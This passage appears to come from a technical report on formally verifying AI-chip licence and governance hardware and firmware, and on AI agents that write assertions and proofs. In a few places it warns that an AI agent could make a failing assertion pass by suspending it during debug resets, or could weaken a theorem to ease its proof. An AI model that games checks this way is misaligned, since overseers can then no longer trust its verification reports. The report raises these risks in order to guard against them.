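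Ploix and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes the core never enters debug mode, because the specification does not describe that mode. They would therefore have missed a debug reset like the one in the licence check. They also did not complete proofs for the multiplication and division instructions. A separate project, VeriCHERI, found a timing leak in the same core that no comparison with the specification could have revealed.

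CHERIoT-Ibex is a small core with a three-stage pipeline. Engineers at the chip designer Arm applied similar methods to much larger processors and obtained only bounded proofs. The counting circuit of a licence check is simpler than CHERIoT-Ibex, so specialists could probably prove it correct today, but nobody is close to doing the same for a whole AI chip.

### Writing assertions with AI

In this work, an AI agent is a language model that can run the verification tools and respond to their results. The tools check whether each proof is valid, so a mistake the model makes in a proof only wastes time. A badly chosen assertion is more dangerous, because no tool can check that it expresses what the engineer meant.

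*From Language to Logic* (2026) lists the common errors when a model writes assertions directly from a specification and RTL: wrong signal names, wrong assumptions about clocks and resets, and wrong timing. The paper's agent looks up signals in the design, queries the formal tool and corrects each assertion after a failed proof. This feedback works well for fixing wrong names, but with resets it could hide a real flaw. If P4 fails during a debug reset, an agent can make the failure disappear by suspending P4 during debug resets.

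Zheng and colleagues describe a related dilemma. An agent that works only from the specification doesn't know the design's signals or exact timing, but one that also reads the RTL may turn the design's mistakes into requirements. In the licence check, an agent that reads the RTL might assert that the counter is zero after a debug reset. The model checker would prove this assertion, and the bug would become part of the specification. It is safer to take the rules from the specification and only the signal names and timing from the RTL.

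Generated assertions can also be true but trivial. Consider this variant of P3, which differs from the original by one character:

```systemverilog
work_cnt > allow_reg |-> !alu_en
```

In a correct design, the counter never exceeds the allowance, so the left side is never true and the assertion holds whether or not the right side is true. Engineers call such an assertion vacuous.

Mutation testing exposes weak assertions by adding small faults to a correct design and counting how many of the faulty versions, or mutants, the assertions catch. If a mutant replaces `<` with `<=` in the first line of the licence check, the chip does one unit of work too many. P3 catches this mutant, but the weak variant misses it. One extra unit of work is harmless, but the same fault in the sequence-number check would make licences reusable.

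Mutants can also reveal that an assertion is missing. Suppose a mutant loads 0 into the counter at power-on instead of the saved value. An owner could then erase the count by switching the chip off and on, but P3 and P4 both still pass, because neither applies during power-on. The surviving mutant tells the engineer to add a third assertion:

```systemverilog
!por_n |=> work_cnt == $past(saved_cnt)
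```

Several groups now build mutation into their AI tools and tests. *AssertLLM2* (2026), a benchmark for generated assertions, supplies 20 versions of each design with one bug each and another version with five bugs. A model checker confirms that each version behaves differently from the original. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) uses mutants while the assertions are being written and rejects assertions that are vacuous or cannot distinguish a faulty design from a sound one. The results depend on which faults the mutants contain. Most mutation tools alter existing lines, so they would rarely add an extra debug reset, and Zheng and colleagues caution that easily detected faults can inflate the scores.

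### Failed proofs and helper assertions

When an assertion fails, someone has to find the cause in a counterexample that may involve hundreds of signals over many ticks. FVDebug, an Nvidia system described by Zheng and colleagues, arranges the trace as a graph of causes and effects. It uses a model to generate arguments for and against each suspicious signal being the cause, and then to propose a fix. On 38 test cases, it repaired 71.1% at the first attempt and 86.8% within five. Nvidia also demonstrated the diagnosis on larger industrial designs, but those demonstrations did not measure repair.

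AI agents have also begun to find helper assertions, which Ploix and colleagues had to find by hand. In the basic method, the agent proposes a set of helpers, the model checker returns the states that make the induction fail, and the agent revises the set. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (November 2026) reports that a leading coding agent used this method to prove assertions that a commercial tool could not fully prove. With the agent's helpers, checking a proof was up to 454 times faster.

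The same paper describes the method as slow and costly. The main assertion stays unproved until the set of helpers is complete, and adding a helper may not bring the proof closer, so the agent has little indication of progress. Experts also find it hard to see why an agent has failed. The paper's system, AFRA, tackles these problems and completes proofs with longer chains of helpers.

These results matter for governance hardware because the shortage of people who can write helper assertions is one reason so few chips have unbounded proofs. The helpers do not have to be taken on trust, since the model checker proves them along with everything else. An agent could spend a week of computing time on the helpers for a licence check and still cost far less than a new tape-out.

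Automating the whole process is harder than automating any single step. Saarthi, a system of AI agents from the German chipmaker Infineon, takes a specification, plans the verification, writes assertions, runs the proofs and analyzes the failures. Zheng and colleagues put its rate of full automation at about 40%, with engineers stepping in when the agents get stuck. That figure is from 2025, and current models are much stronger.

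### Finding bugs

Hardware hacking competitions allow different methods to be compared on the same design. The organisers insert bugs into a large open-source chip and give contestants its RTL and documentation. Paria and colleagues worked on faulty versions of OpenTitan in three competitions in 2024 and 2025. Using simulation, they found that debug functions stayed on in the state meant for finished products, a bug similar to the one planted in the licence check. With a lint tool, which scans source code for suspicious patterns, they found that the power manager skipped the integrity check on the read-only start-up memory, which undermines secure boot. With GPT-4o, now an old model, they found that a fixed setting allowed the encryption circuit's protection against power measurements to be switched off.

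None of these methods found everything, and Paria and colleagues treat every AI finding as a suspicion until a simulation or a formal tool reproduces it. Zheng and colleagues report results that support this caution. MARVEL, a 2025 system in which several AI agents searched a similar competition chip, produced 51 findings, of which 19 were real vulnerabilities, 14 were warnings and 18 were hallucinations.

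AI can also look for bugs that a mature test suite has missed. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) used a small model to insert single-line bugs into RTL and kept only those that the design's complete test suite missed. A model checker then confirmed that each bug changed the design's behaviour. An AI system compared the behaviour of these designs with the written specification and caught at least 41 of the 68 bugs. Some of the other 27 may not violate any stated requirement. Catching 60% of the bugs that every existing test missed is useful, although bugs inserted by a small model may be easier to find than those a skilled designer makes.

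### From finding a bug to repairing it

*SecRTL-Bench* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of current models. The benchmark, published in November, contains 413 security bugs in 270 designs from eight open-source projects, including OpenTitan. The average faulty design has about 3,800 lines of code. Simulation confirmed that every bug causes a security violation. Each of nine models had to decide whether a design was faulty, name the type of weakness, point to the faulty lines and write a repair, relying on its own earlier answers at each stage. The table gives results for five of them. The first three columns come from runs in which the models could consult a catalogue of hardware weaknesses.

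| Model | Detects the bug | Locates it (score out of 100) | Repairs it | Repairs it when told where it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73.9% | 51.2 | 70.9% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.2% | 37.4 | 63.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.3% | 36.1 | 60.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.5% | 23.0 | 43.0% | 97.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.9% | 4.6 | 25.7% | 72.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 flagged more of the faulty designs than any other model but rarely identified the lines containing the bugs, so its detection rate is weak evidence that it understood them. Gemini 4 Argon repaired nearly as many bugs as it detected and had the best overall score, 59.8 out of 100. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second. Its weights are public, so a chipmaker that will not send unreleased designs to an outside company could run the model on its own computers.

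The last column shows that writing the repair is the easy part. When given the faulty lines, the type of weakness and the security requirement, six of the nine models repaired more than 80% of the bugs. A separate test of how well models locate bugs suggests that the security requirement helps more than the type of weakness. Telling the models what the design was supposed to guarantee raised their scores by 11.1 points on average, while adding the correct type of weakness raised them by only another 0.05.

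The benchmark gave the models no counterexamples, so it probably understates what an agent could do with a good set of assertions. A failed assertion identifies the broken requirement, and the counterexample trace shows which signals were involved. In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026), a study of RISC-V processors, assertions narrowed the location of every inserted bug to 200 to 300 lines.

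Feedback from tools improves repairs. *REFORGE* (Hossain, Paria and colleagues, November 2026) tested three AI systems, based on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet and Grok 4.6, on 32 faulty designs with three kinds of prompt, for a total of 288 runs. The main test used 21 published bugs, or 63 runs for each kind of prompt. With only the faulty code and a request to fix it, the systems produced at least one checked repair in 32 runs. Adding information about the design's structure and the failing test raised this to 45, and adding an explanation of why the previous attempt had failed raised it to 51. The fullest prompts used 47% more tokens than the simplest, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. All three systems also fixed a competition bug from OpenTitan with every kind of prompt, although Hossain and colleagues had first cut the affected circuit out of the chip and simplified it.

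The number of repairs that count as successful depends heavily on the standard of proof. The systems produced 430 repairs that passed their functional tests, but only 109 passed every applicable check, including a proof of equivalence to the correct design and limits on area, delay and power. Most of the others were not shown to be wrong. For 290 of the 430, the tool could establish only that the repaired design matched the correct one for a bounded number of ticks, never more than 20. It produced unbounded results only for circuits with no memory of earlier ticks. A licence check needs that memory, so this tool could have given it only a bounded proof.

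Models may also have seen some of the test material during training. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) cites a study that found nearly all of a standard Verilog benchmark in the training data of most commercial models. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by renaming the signals in ten faulty designs of their own, and separately by restructuring the code. The AI produced a version that passed the security checks for nine of the original designs, seven of the renamed ones and seven of the restructured ones. Memorization therefore explains at most part of the success, but ten designs are too few to show how much. A manufacturer's unreleased governance circuit would be a fairer test, since no model could have trained on it.

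## Proving that firmware is correct

P1 (only a validly signed licence raises the allowance) and P2 (no licence works twice) depend mostly on firmware. An owner who profits from a bug will refuse a patch, so the licence code should be correct before the first chip ships.

Model checkers work on programs as well as circuits. But a program loops over data of varying length and follows pointers through a large memory, so its states multiply even faster. For a complete guarantee, engineers usually turn to a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq that checks every step of a formal proof. A firmware proof has five parts:

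1. Engineers write a specification of what the code must do or must never do.
2. They give the proof assistant a mathematical model of the code. They can translate the source code into logic, or take the compiled machine instructions and describe what each one does to the processor's registers and memory.
3. They find invariants, facts that stay true while the program runs. Every loop needs one.
4. They prove that each step of the code preserves the invariants, and that the invariants imply the specification.
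5. The proof assistant's kernel, a small program that knows only the rules of logic, checks the whole proof.

Parts 3 and 4 have traditionally taken most of the work. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) called proof writing one of the best applications for language models, because the proof checker's kernel rejects any invalid proof. As with assertions about circuits, a mistake in the specification or the model of the code is a greater danger than an invalid proof.

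### The proof for the licence check

In C, the five steps of the licence check might look like this:

```c
int accept(const uint8_t *file, size_t len)
{
    licence l;
    if (len != sizeof l)                return REJECT;
    memcpy(&l, file, sizeof l);                         // private copy
    if (!sig_valid(&l, AUTHORITY_KEY))  return REJECT;  // step 1
    if (l.chip_id != MY_ID)             return REJECT;  // step 2
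    if (l.seq <= read_seq())            return REJECT;  // step 3
    write_seq(l.seq);                                   // step 4
    write_allow(read_allow() + l.allowance);            // step 5
    return ACCEPT;
}
```

P2 concerns licences that the chip accepted in the past, so the proof needs a record of them. Call it H, the list of all licences that have ever raised the allowance. H exists only in the proof and takes up no memory on the chip. If S is the stored sequence number and A is the allowance register, the invariant I has three parts:

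- I1: Every licence in H has a valid signature and names this chip.
- I2: The licences in H all have different sequence numbers, and none of the numbers is above S.
- I3: A equals the sum of the allowances in H.

P1 follows from I1 and I3, because only signed licences contribute to the allowance. P2 follows from I1 and I2. A licence that worked twice on one chip would appear in H twice with the same number, and a licence that worked on two chips would have to name both. This argument requires the factory to give every chip a different identity.

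The theorem to prove is {I} accept(file, len) {I}. In this notation, called a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the code C runs, then Q is true afterwards. I is true when the chip leaves the factory, with S and A at zero and H empty. If every call preserves I, and nothing else changes S or A, then I stays true for the life of the chip.

If any check fails, the function returns before writing anything, so I still holds. If all the checks pass, the licence has a valid signature, names this chip and has a sequence number above S.

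Step 4 sets S to the new sequence number. I1 and I3 do not involve S, so this step does not affect them. I2 still holds because every number in H was at most the old S, and the new S is larger. Every number in H is therefore now strictly below S.

Step 5 adds the licence's allowance to A, and the proof adds the licence to H at the same moment. I1 holds because the licence passed the checks. I2 holds because the licence's number equals S while all the others are below S. I3 holds because both sides grow by the same amount.

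A proof assistant would reject that last sentence, because a 64-bit register wraps around at 2^64. The engineer would still have to show that A + l.allowance stays below that limit. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would take 292 years to use up an allowance of 2^64, but one licence with a mistyped allowance could overflow the register at once. The firmware needs another check to reject such a licence before step 4, so that it does not use up a sequence number.

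The proof also fails if the code contains either of the mistakes described earlier. If step 3 uses `<` instead of `<=`, the engineer knows only that the new number is at least S. H may already contain a licence with that number, so they cannot prove I2. If steps 4 and 5 are swapped, H briefly contains a number above S. This breaks I2, and an owner who cuts the power at that moment could reuse the licence. To cover power cuts, the proof has to establish I after every write as well as at the end. The order in the code above allows this, provided that every write either completes or leaves the old value in place.

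Two facts remain to be proved elsewhere. The first is that `sig_valid` returns true exactly when the equation in the published signature standard holds. (Cryptography assumes that nobody can satisfy the equation without the private key, and no proof about code can establish this.) Verified cryptographic code is becoming common. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs, partly written by AI agents, that Microsoft's code correctly implements the standards for SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers. If a standard is transcribed incorrectly, such a proof shows only that the code matches the incorrect specification. Symbolic Software (2026) alleges that the specification for a rival's verified ML-KEM library had a wrong constant.

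The second fact is that no other code on the chip writes to S or A. This is much harder to prove because it concerns all the firmware that shares the processor. For example, a bug in the code that controls the fans could let an owner overwrite the allowance.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

An operating-system kernel that isolates programs from each other can keep the fan code separate from the licence code. The best-known kernel with a proof of such isolation is seL4. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 has only 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly, but that the original verification took about 20 person-years and the proofs now run to roughly 200,000 lines of Isabelle. At the same rate, 5,000 lines of licensing and update firmware would need about 115,000 lines of proof and more than 11 years of an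 expert's time, which is longer than most AI chips take to become obsolete.

The seL4 proofs work by refinement. The verifiers wrote a short abstract description of the kernel and proved that the C code never does anything the description forbids, so a property they prove about the description also holds for the C code. Proofcraft, the company that maintains the proofs, has since proved confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors, which means that a program running on seL4 cannot learn information without authorisation. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, this completes the isolation proof on that architecture, under a published list of assumptions.

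A proof about C code does not cover mistakes by the compiler. Step 3 of the licence check, for example, might compile to two Arm instructions, `cmp` to compare the numbers and `b.ls` to jump to the rejection code if the new number is lower or the same. If a faulty compiler emitted `b.lo`, which jumps only if the number is strictly lower, licences would be reusable even though the C code was correct. A compiler with its own correctness proof would rule this out. Colias Group (2025) gives two reasons for not using one with seL4: the kernel would run slower than if compiled with GCC, an ordinary compiler, and the compiler's proof uses a different logic and interpretation of C from seL4's. seL4 instead uses translation validation, which compares each compiled kernel with its C code and proves that the two match.

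### AI provers on seL4's theorems

Researchers use seL4's proofs to test AI provers because the proofs are public and hard. They usually give the AI a theorem that experts have already stated and proved, hide the proof, and ask the AI to write its own.

| Prover | Test | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 340 selected theorems, mostly with short proofs | 20% or 27% |
| FVEL (fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters) | 1,077 theorems | 8% |
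| AutoReal (fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters) | 660 theorems from all ten parts of the project | 51.7% |
| Stepwise (fine-tuned models of similar size or smaller, with search) | FVEL's benchmark | Up to 77.6% |

The table gives two figures for GPT-4 because two papers quote different results. Zhang and colleagues, who built AutoReal, quote 27% from the original study. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents Stepwise, quotes 20%. The systems were evaluated on different tests, so the table shows rapid progress but not an exact ranking.

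Much of Stepwise's success comes from the tools around the language model. The model suggests several possible next steps in a proof, and Isabelle tries them. Simple rules repair some of the steps that Isabelle rejects. Other tools then look for counterexamples to the remaining goals, and Stepwise abandons any partial proof for which they find one. It continues from the proof state that the model rates most promising. If the search ends without a complete proof, Isabelle's automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tries to prove the remaining goals.

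He and colleagues show why this machinery helped. According to one seL4 theorem, exchanging two capabilities (tokens that give a program access to something) in a kernel with no dangling pointers does not create any. An expert proved it in three steps. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, leading models in late 2025, correctly identified what the theorem was about but failed to prove it, even after several rounds of error messages. They misused one of the project's own proof commands and cited lemmas that do not exist.

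AutoReal takes a simpler approach and writes each proof in one go, with an explanation of every step. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 explained steps from seL4 proofs, leaving out the theorems used to test it. It also proved 53.9% of 451 theorems from three cryptography projects. The model is small enough to run on a chipmaker's own computers.

An AI that proves 77.6% of theorems can probably write a smaller share of the proof text, because long proofs are harder to find than short ones and take up more lines. Nearly 40% of the theorems in GPT-4's test had one-line proofs. He and colleagues also used a measure closer to labour, and found that experts' proof-writing effort fell by 79.8% on average when they worked with Stepwise.

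The tests also leave out much of the work of verification. The experts who verified seL4 had to work out which 20,000 or so theorems and lemmas they needed to prove that the code has the security properties. In the tests, the AI starts with that list, but an AI agent that verifies new firmware has to come up with the list itself.

Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Lean and Claude to specify and verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that prevents unsafe use of references. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new proof strategies. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that they produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. That is a speed-up of four or five times, with models that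 were current in early 2026. Two projects from the autumn went much further.

### No crashes in 123 libraries

On 22 October, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents these proofs as a response to AI that easily finds and exploits bugs.

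Writing specifications for so many libraries by hand would have been a large job, so the researchers reused existing tests. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source code on random inputs and watches for crashes, so each already has fuzz tests, small programs that pass a block of bytes to the library. The researchers automatically converted these tests into statements that the code does not crash on any input, and Claude wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 such tests. For every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

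The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A few thousand lines of C compile to about that many instructions, so the firmware for licensing and updates would be no larger than the many programs Claude handled in this work.

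A faulty program cannot be proved correct, so failed proof attempts exposed bugs. Claude found hundreds that years of fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A few proofs covered more than crashes. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard.

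For the licence check, a no-crash proof would rule out the attack with an overlong licence file. The 64-megabyte limit would not matter, since a licence is a few hundred bytes long. But the proof would not rule out a chip that accepts the same licence every morning, because accepting it again does not cause a crash. Somebody has to write down P2 to exclude that behaviour.

The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. According to OpenNET, the model mainly omits concurrent threads, dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts) and hardware malfunctions. Anthropic acknowledges that most users run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, where the compiled code is different.

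### Signal's protocol down to machine code

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, addressed a deeper specification: the security guarantees of the protocol behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. These are much harder to state than "does not crash". One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today cannot read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes safe again some time after an attacker has had access to a phone. Cryptographers had studied these guarantees for the protocol's design. *AlphaProof Code* proved them for the compiled program, and describes its proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

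The system's division of work suits governance firmware well. One AI agent drafts specifications under human guidance, and people approve them. A team of other agents then writes the proofs without human help. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification, so the agents cannot make their task easier by weakening the theorem.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and a description of what each 64-bit Arm instruction does. People have to get only these trusted lines right.

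The proofs use two models of an attacker. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is unbreakable without the key, and covers every way an attacker could intercept, alter and replay messages. A computational proof is more realistic because it represents messages as strings of bits. It shows that an attacker with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of success, provided the underlying cryptography is sound. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the computational results cover attackers with ordinary computers, while a separate symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the opening handshake against a future quantum computer.

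The project took four weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, though this comparison slightly overstates the AI's advantage. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) points out that the work built partly on earlier verification of Signal by people. It also needed a great deal of computing. People reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged about 1% of the material for people to check more closely.

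The proofs uncovered no new flaws in Signal. To check that the method could have found some, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies of the program. In both cases the system proved that the faulty version violated one of the security theorems. This is the formal counterpart of mutation testing, although two bugs are a small sample.

DeepMind verified a small command-line program that uses Signal's library to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. The proofs don't cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or leaks through timing or power use. Leaving out key generation and leaks would matter a great deal for a chip's attestation key, but much less for P1 and P2.

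P1 and P2 are easier to state than Signal's promises, so the two projects together suggest that AI could now prove the licence function correct, down to its machine instructions, in weeks at most. It is less clear that AI could do the same for the surrounding firmware.

### What is different about firmware

Firmware is in some ways easier to verify than an ordinary program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what it took to prove a security property of a simple Linux program on an x86 processor. Before reaching its own code, the program runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as a comparable RISC-V program. One step, comparing two strings, takes 316 highly optimised instructions with 45 jumps in the standard x86 library, but only 14 instructions with 4 jumps in a simple RISC-V version. Firmware avoids most of this complexity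 because it runs on small processors without a general-purpose operating system. Nvidia builds many of the processors inside its GPUs on RISC-V, the architecture used in Anthropic's study.

Firmware is also harder to prove correct because it rarely runs without outside interference. Interrupts can suspend a function between any two instructions, and other processors and devices may share the firmware's memory. Leip's proof assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with it, and the fuzz-test proofs leave out concurrent threads.

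The line marked "private copy" in the licence function prevents the owner from changing a licence after its signature has been checked. Without it, the function would read the licence directly from the memory where it arrived, which the owner's computer can also write to. The owner could submit a genuine licence, wait for the signature check to pass, and then raise the six-day allowance before step 5 read it. This flawed code could still be proved correct if the proof assumed that the shared memory didn't change. A sound proof must allow that memory to change at every instruction, and would succeed only if the function made the private copy.

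Verification researchers know how to prove firmware correct, but it takes a lot of work. For xv6, a small operating system used in teaching, researchers have proved properties of the compiled kernel on a model with eight RISC-V cores, interrupts, a disk that writes directly to memory, and power failures at any moment. The model covers nearly all the conditions the licence check has to withstand, but xv6 is much simpler than an AI chip's firmware, and the devices xv6 controls are well documented.

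Device registers also make the proof harder. Firmware controls hardware by reading and writing these registers at special addresses, but they do not behave like ordinary memory. Reading a register twice may give two different values, and writing to one may start a timer or blow a fuse. Someone has to describe each device in logic, usually from the manufacturer's manual. For the licence check, the description of the flash memory is critical. If a power cut can leave a half-written sequence number and the description omits this, S might end up lower than before, and old licences would work again. The proof of I would still be valid for the memory as described, but it would not apply to the real chip.

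Tools that start from source code often stop at this boundary. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero's *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes a method in which software translates programs from Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, into Lean, and AI provers complete the proofs. The method works for what Rust programmers call safe code, but code that touches device memory directly is usually "unsafe". The researchers' company, Runtime Verification, recommends proving the safe core this way and using other tools, some still emerging, for the rest (*From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*). When the company applied the method to a Rust component of Linux, it rewrote the parts that its tools could not translate and used automatic checks during compilation to tie the rewritten parts to the originals (*Verifying Linux's Rust Code*). Those checks are weaker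 than a proof that both versions behave alike.

Proofs about machine instructions avoid the problem of unsafe code, because at that level a device register is just another address. They also handle the special compiler settings and hand-written assembly found throughout most vendors' firmware. They still need a description of every device and of any instructions the vendor has added to the standard set. The manufacturer already has these details, but an outside verifier may not.

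### Writing new firmware to be provable

A governance mechanism will need some new firmware anyway, so its designers can write it in a form that is easier to prove correct. One option is SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language in which programmers write specifications next to the code and an automatic prover checks that the code meets them. Nvidia already uses SPARK for some of its security firmware.

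Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, tested how well an AI agent works under these conditions. The method treats the agent as unreliable and puts all its code through four kinds of checks. Proof comes first because it covers all inputs. It is followed by tests with known answers from official standards, tests against independent programs such as OpenSSL, and measurements of whether the running time depends on secret data. In a commentary on the study, Vaughan (2026) reports that the agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption routines and the code that reads digital certificates, and that the prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand.

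Several critical defects nevertheless got past the proofs, which is the best argument for keeping Philipp's other three checks. Trials against independent programs are especially useful because they test whether the specification matches how everyone else understands the standard. A licence check would be the only one of its kind, so there would be no independent programs to test it against. Its makers could instead pay a second team to write the authority's side of the system from the same document, then test whether the two sides work together.

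A researcher at the security company zkSecurity goes further and does without the compiler. AI agents write RISC-V assembly code and a Lean proof that the code is correct. The idea dates from 2013, but writing such proofs by hand took too much work to be attractive. A few hundred instructions of licence-checking code would be a good candidate for this method.

### Updates

Code that installs new firmware has much the same structure as the licence function. It checks a signature, compares a version number with a stored minimum and writes to permanent memory. Its proof needs a similar invariant, that the chip runs only signed releases at or above the minimum version and that the minimum never falls. Each licence must have a higher number than the last, but a chip starts the same firmware repeatedly, so secure boot must accept a version number equal to the minimum. To protect the owner, the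 update code must also guarantee that a power cut during installation never leaves the chip without a complete, valid release. Designers usually achieve this by keeping the old release until the new one is in place.

A proof about machine code applies only to that exact code, so every update requires more proof work. When a manufacturer changes one function or switches to a new compiler, addresses move and parts of the proof stop working. Zhang and colleagues list this maintenance as part of the work that people must keep doing for seL4. AI agents may help even more with this maintenance than with the first proof, because most of the old proof still applies and Claude repaired broken steps well in Sergey's project.

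If proofs were easy to repair, governance firmware could be held to a stricter rule that every release must come with a new proof of the same theorems. A regulator, or each of several governments that distrust one another, could run the proof checker on its own computers and would not have to trust the manufacturer or the AI that wrote the proof. They would all have to agree on the specification, but they could do that once.

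This would not help with Davidad's wish to change FlexHEG's rules within ten minutes in an emergency, because no current system could reliably produce a new machine-code proof that fast. It would be better to prove once that the rule interpreter never sends the owner's data out of the device, whatever the rules contain. New rules would then need no new proof of that property.

### Joining the firmware proof to the chip

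A proof about machine instructions assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as the manual describes. This assumption can fail, as Ploix and colleagues showed when they found bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex by comparing it with its formal specification.

That comparison can also remove the assumption. Engineers can prove that the firmware satisfies P1 and P2 whenever the processor follows a specification, and that the circuit follows the same specification. Together, the two proofs show that the circuit running this firmware satisfies P1 and P2. People then no longer have to trust the specification, because a mistake in it would either make one of the proofs fail or not affect the result.

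CHERIoT suits this approach because its hardware stops programs from widening their pointers. That also helps with the harder of the two facts left over from the licence proof, that no other code writes to S or A. If the fan-control code never receives a pointer to the allowance register, it cannot write there, however many bugs it has. Engineers would have to verify the licence code, the code that hands out pointers at start-up and any code that manages pointers afterwards, but not the rest of the firmware. CHERIoT belongs to a family of designs called CHERI, and Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers, describes machine-checked proofs that the CHERI architecture provides specific security properties.

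The link between the hardware and firmware proofs still has gaps. The hardware proof uses a commercial model checker and the firmware proof would use a proof assistant, so someone must check that the specification means the same thing in both tools. The proof of CHERIoT-Ibex also excludes debug mode, which an owner with physical access would try to use.

Its missing proofs for multiplication and division matter because the usual ways of checking a digital signature consist largely of multiplying big numbers, so P1 would depend on instructions that nobody has finished verifying. A separate circuit for signatures would avoid those instructions but would need its own proof. Designers could instead choose a hash-based signature scheme, which needs no multiplication and relies on a function such as SHA-3. The signatures are larger, typically several kilobytes, but that is acceptable for a chip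 that reads one licence every six days.

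## What a machine-written proof leaves to trust

A proof checker spares people from reading a machine-written proof, but they still have to rely on everything the proof takes for granted. This is the trusted base, and for Signal's protocol it came to about 26,000 lines, against 6.5 million lines of proof. For the licence check it has four parts:

| Part | What has to be right | Example of an error |
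|---|---|---|
| Specification | The theorem means what people intend by P1 and P2 | The theorem allows a chip to accept a licence twice |
| Machine model | The real processor and memory behave as the proof assumes | A power cut leaves a half-written sequence number |
| Proof checker | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets someone prove a false theorem |
| Compiler and runtime | They preserve the meaning of the programs that depend on them | A faulty compiler turns `<=` into `<` |

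A runtime is the supporting code, such as a memory allocator, that a program uses as it runs. Bugs in a compiler or runtime can break the firmware if the proof covers its source code rather than its machine instructions. They can also break the proof checker, which is itself a compiled program.

### A specification that allows replay

Replacing `<=` with `<` in the licence function made its proof fail, but only because the specification was right. Suppose an AI agent drafts both the code and the specification, and borrows the rule for secure boot, where a version number may equal the stored minimum. In Lean, a simplified version without signatures and chip identities might look like this:

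```lean
structure State where
  seq   : Nat
  allow : Nat

structure Licence where
  seq       : Nat
  allowance : Nat

def accept (s : State) (l : Licence) : Option State :=
  if l.seq < s.seq then none
  else some { seq := l.seq, allow := s.allow + l.allowance }

theorem P2 (s t : State) (l : Licence)
    (h : accept s l = some t) : s.seq ≤ l.seq := by
  unfold accept at h
  split at h
  · contradiction
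  · omega
```

The function `accept` returns `none` if the chip rejects the licence, and otherwise returns the chip's new state. According to the theorem, whenever the chip accepts a licence, the licence's number is at least as large as the stored one. The last four lines prove this, but despite its name, the theorem is not P2.

If the stored number is 6, the owner can present licence 7 and receive six days of work. The stored number then becomes 7. The owner can present the same licence again, and the chip accepts it because 7 is not lower than 7. Presenting it 64 times gives more than a year of work.

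A better theorem would describe the result that people want instead of the comparison that is supposed to achieve it:

```lean
theorem P2b (s t : State) (l : Licence)
    (h : accept s l = some t) : accept t l = none
```

P2b states that a chip will reject a licence it has just accepted if the same licence comes next. Nobody can prove this about the faulty code, but P2b is still too weak, because code that rejected a licence only when its number equalled the stored one would satisfy it. An owner with licences 7 and 8 could then alternate between them forever. The invariant I2 excludes both faults because it covers every licence the chip has ever accepted.

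The checker cannot detect a weak theorem, but several quick methods can. The simplest is to run the code on awkward cases. A tester who presents licence 7 twice, or presents 7, then 8, then 7 again, will see the chip accept a licence it should refuse. In mutation testing, an engineer weakens the comparison in correct code, and if the proof still passes, the theorem is too weak. A reviewer who has not seen the code can also restate the theorem in plain words and compare the result with "no licence works twice".

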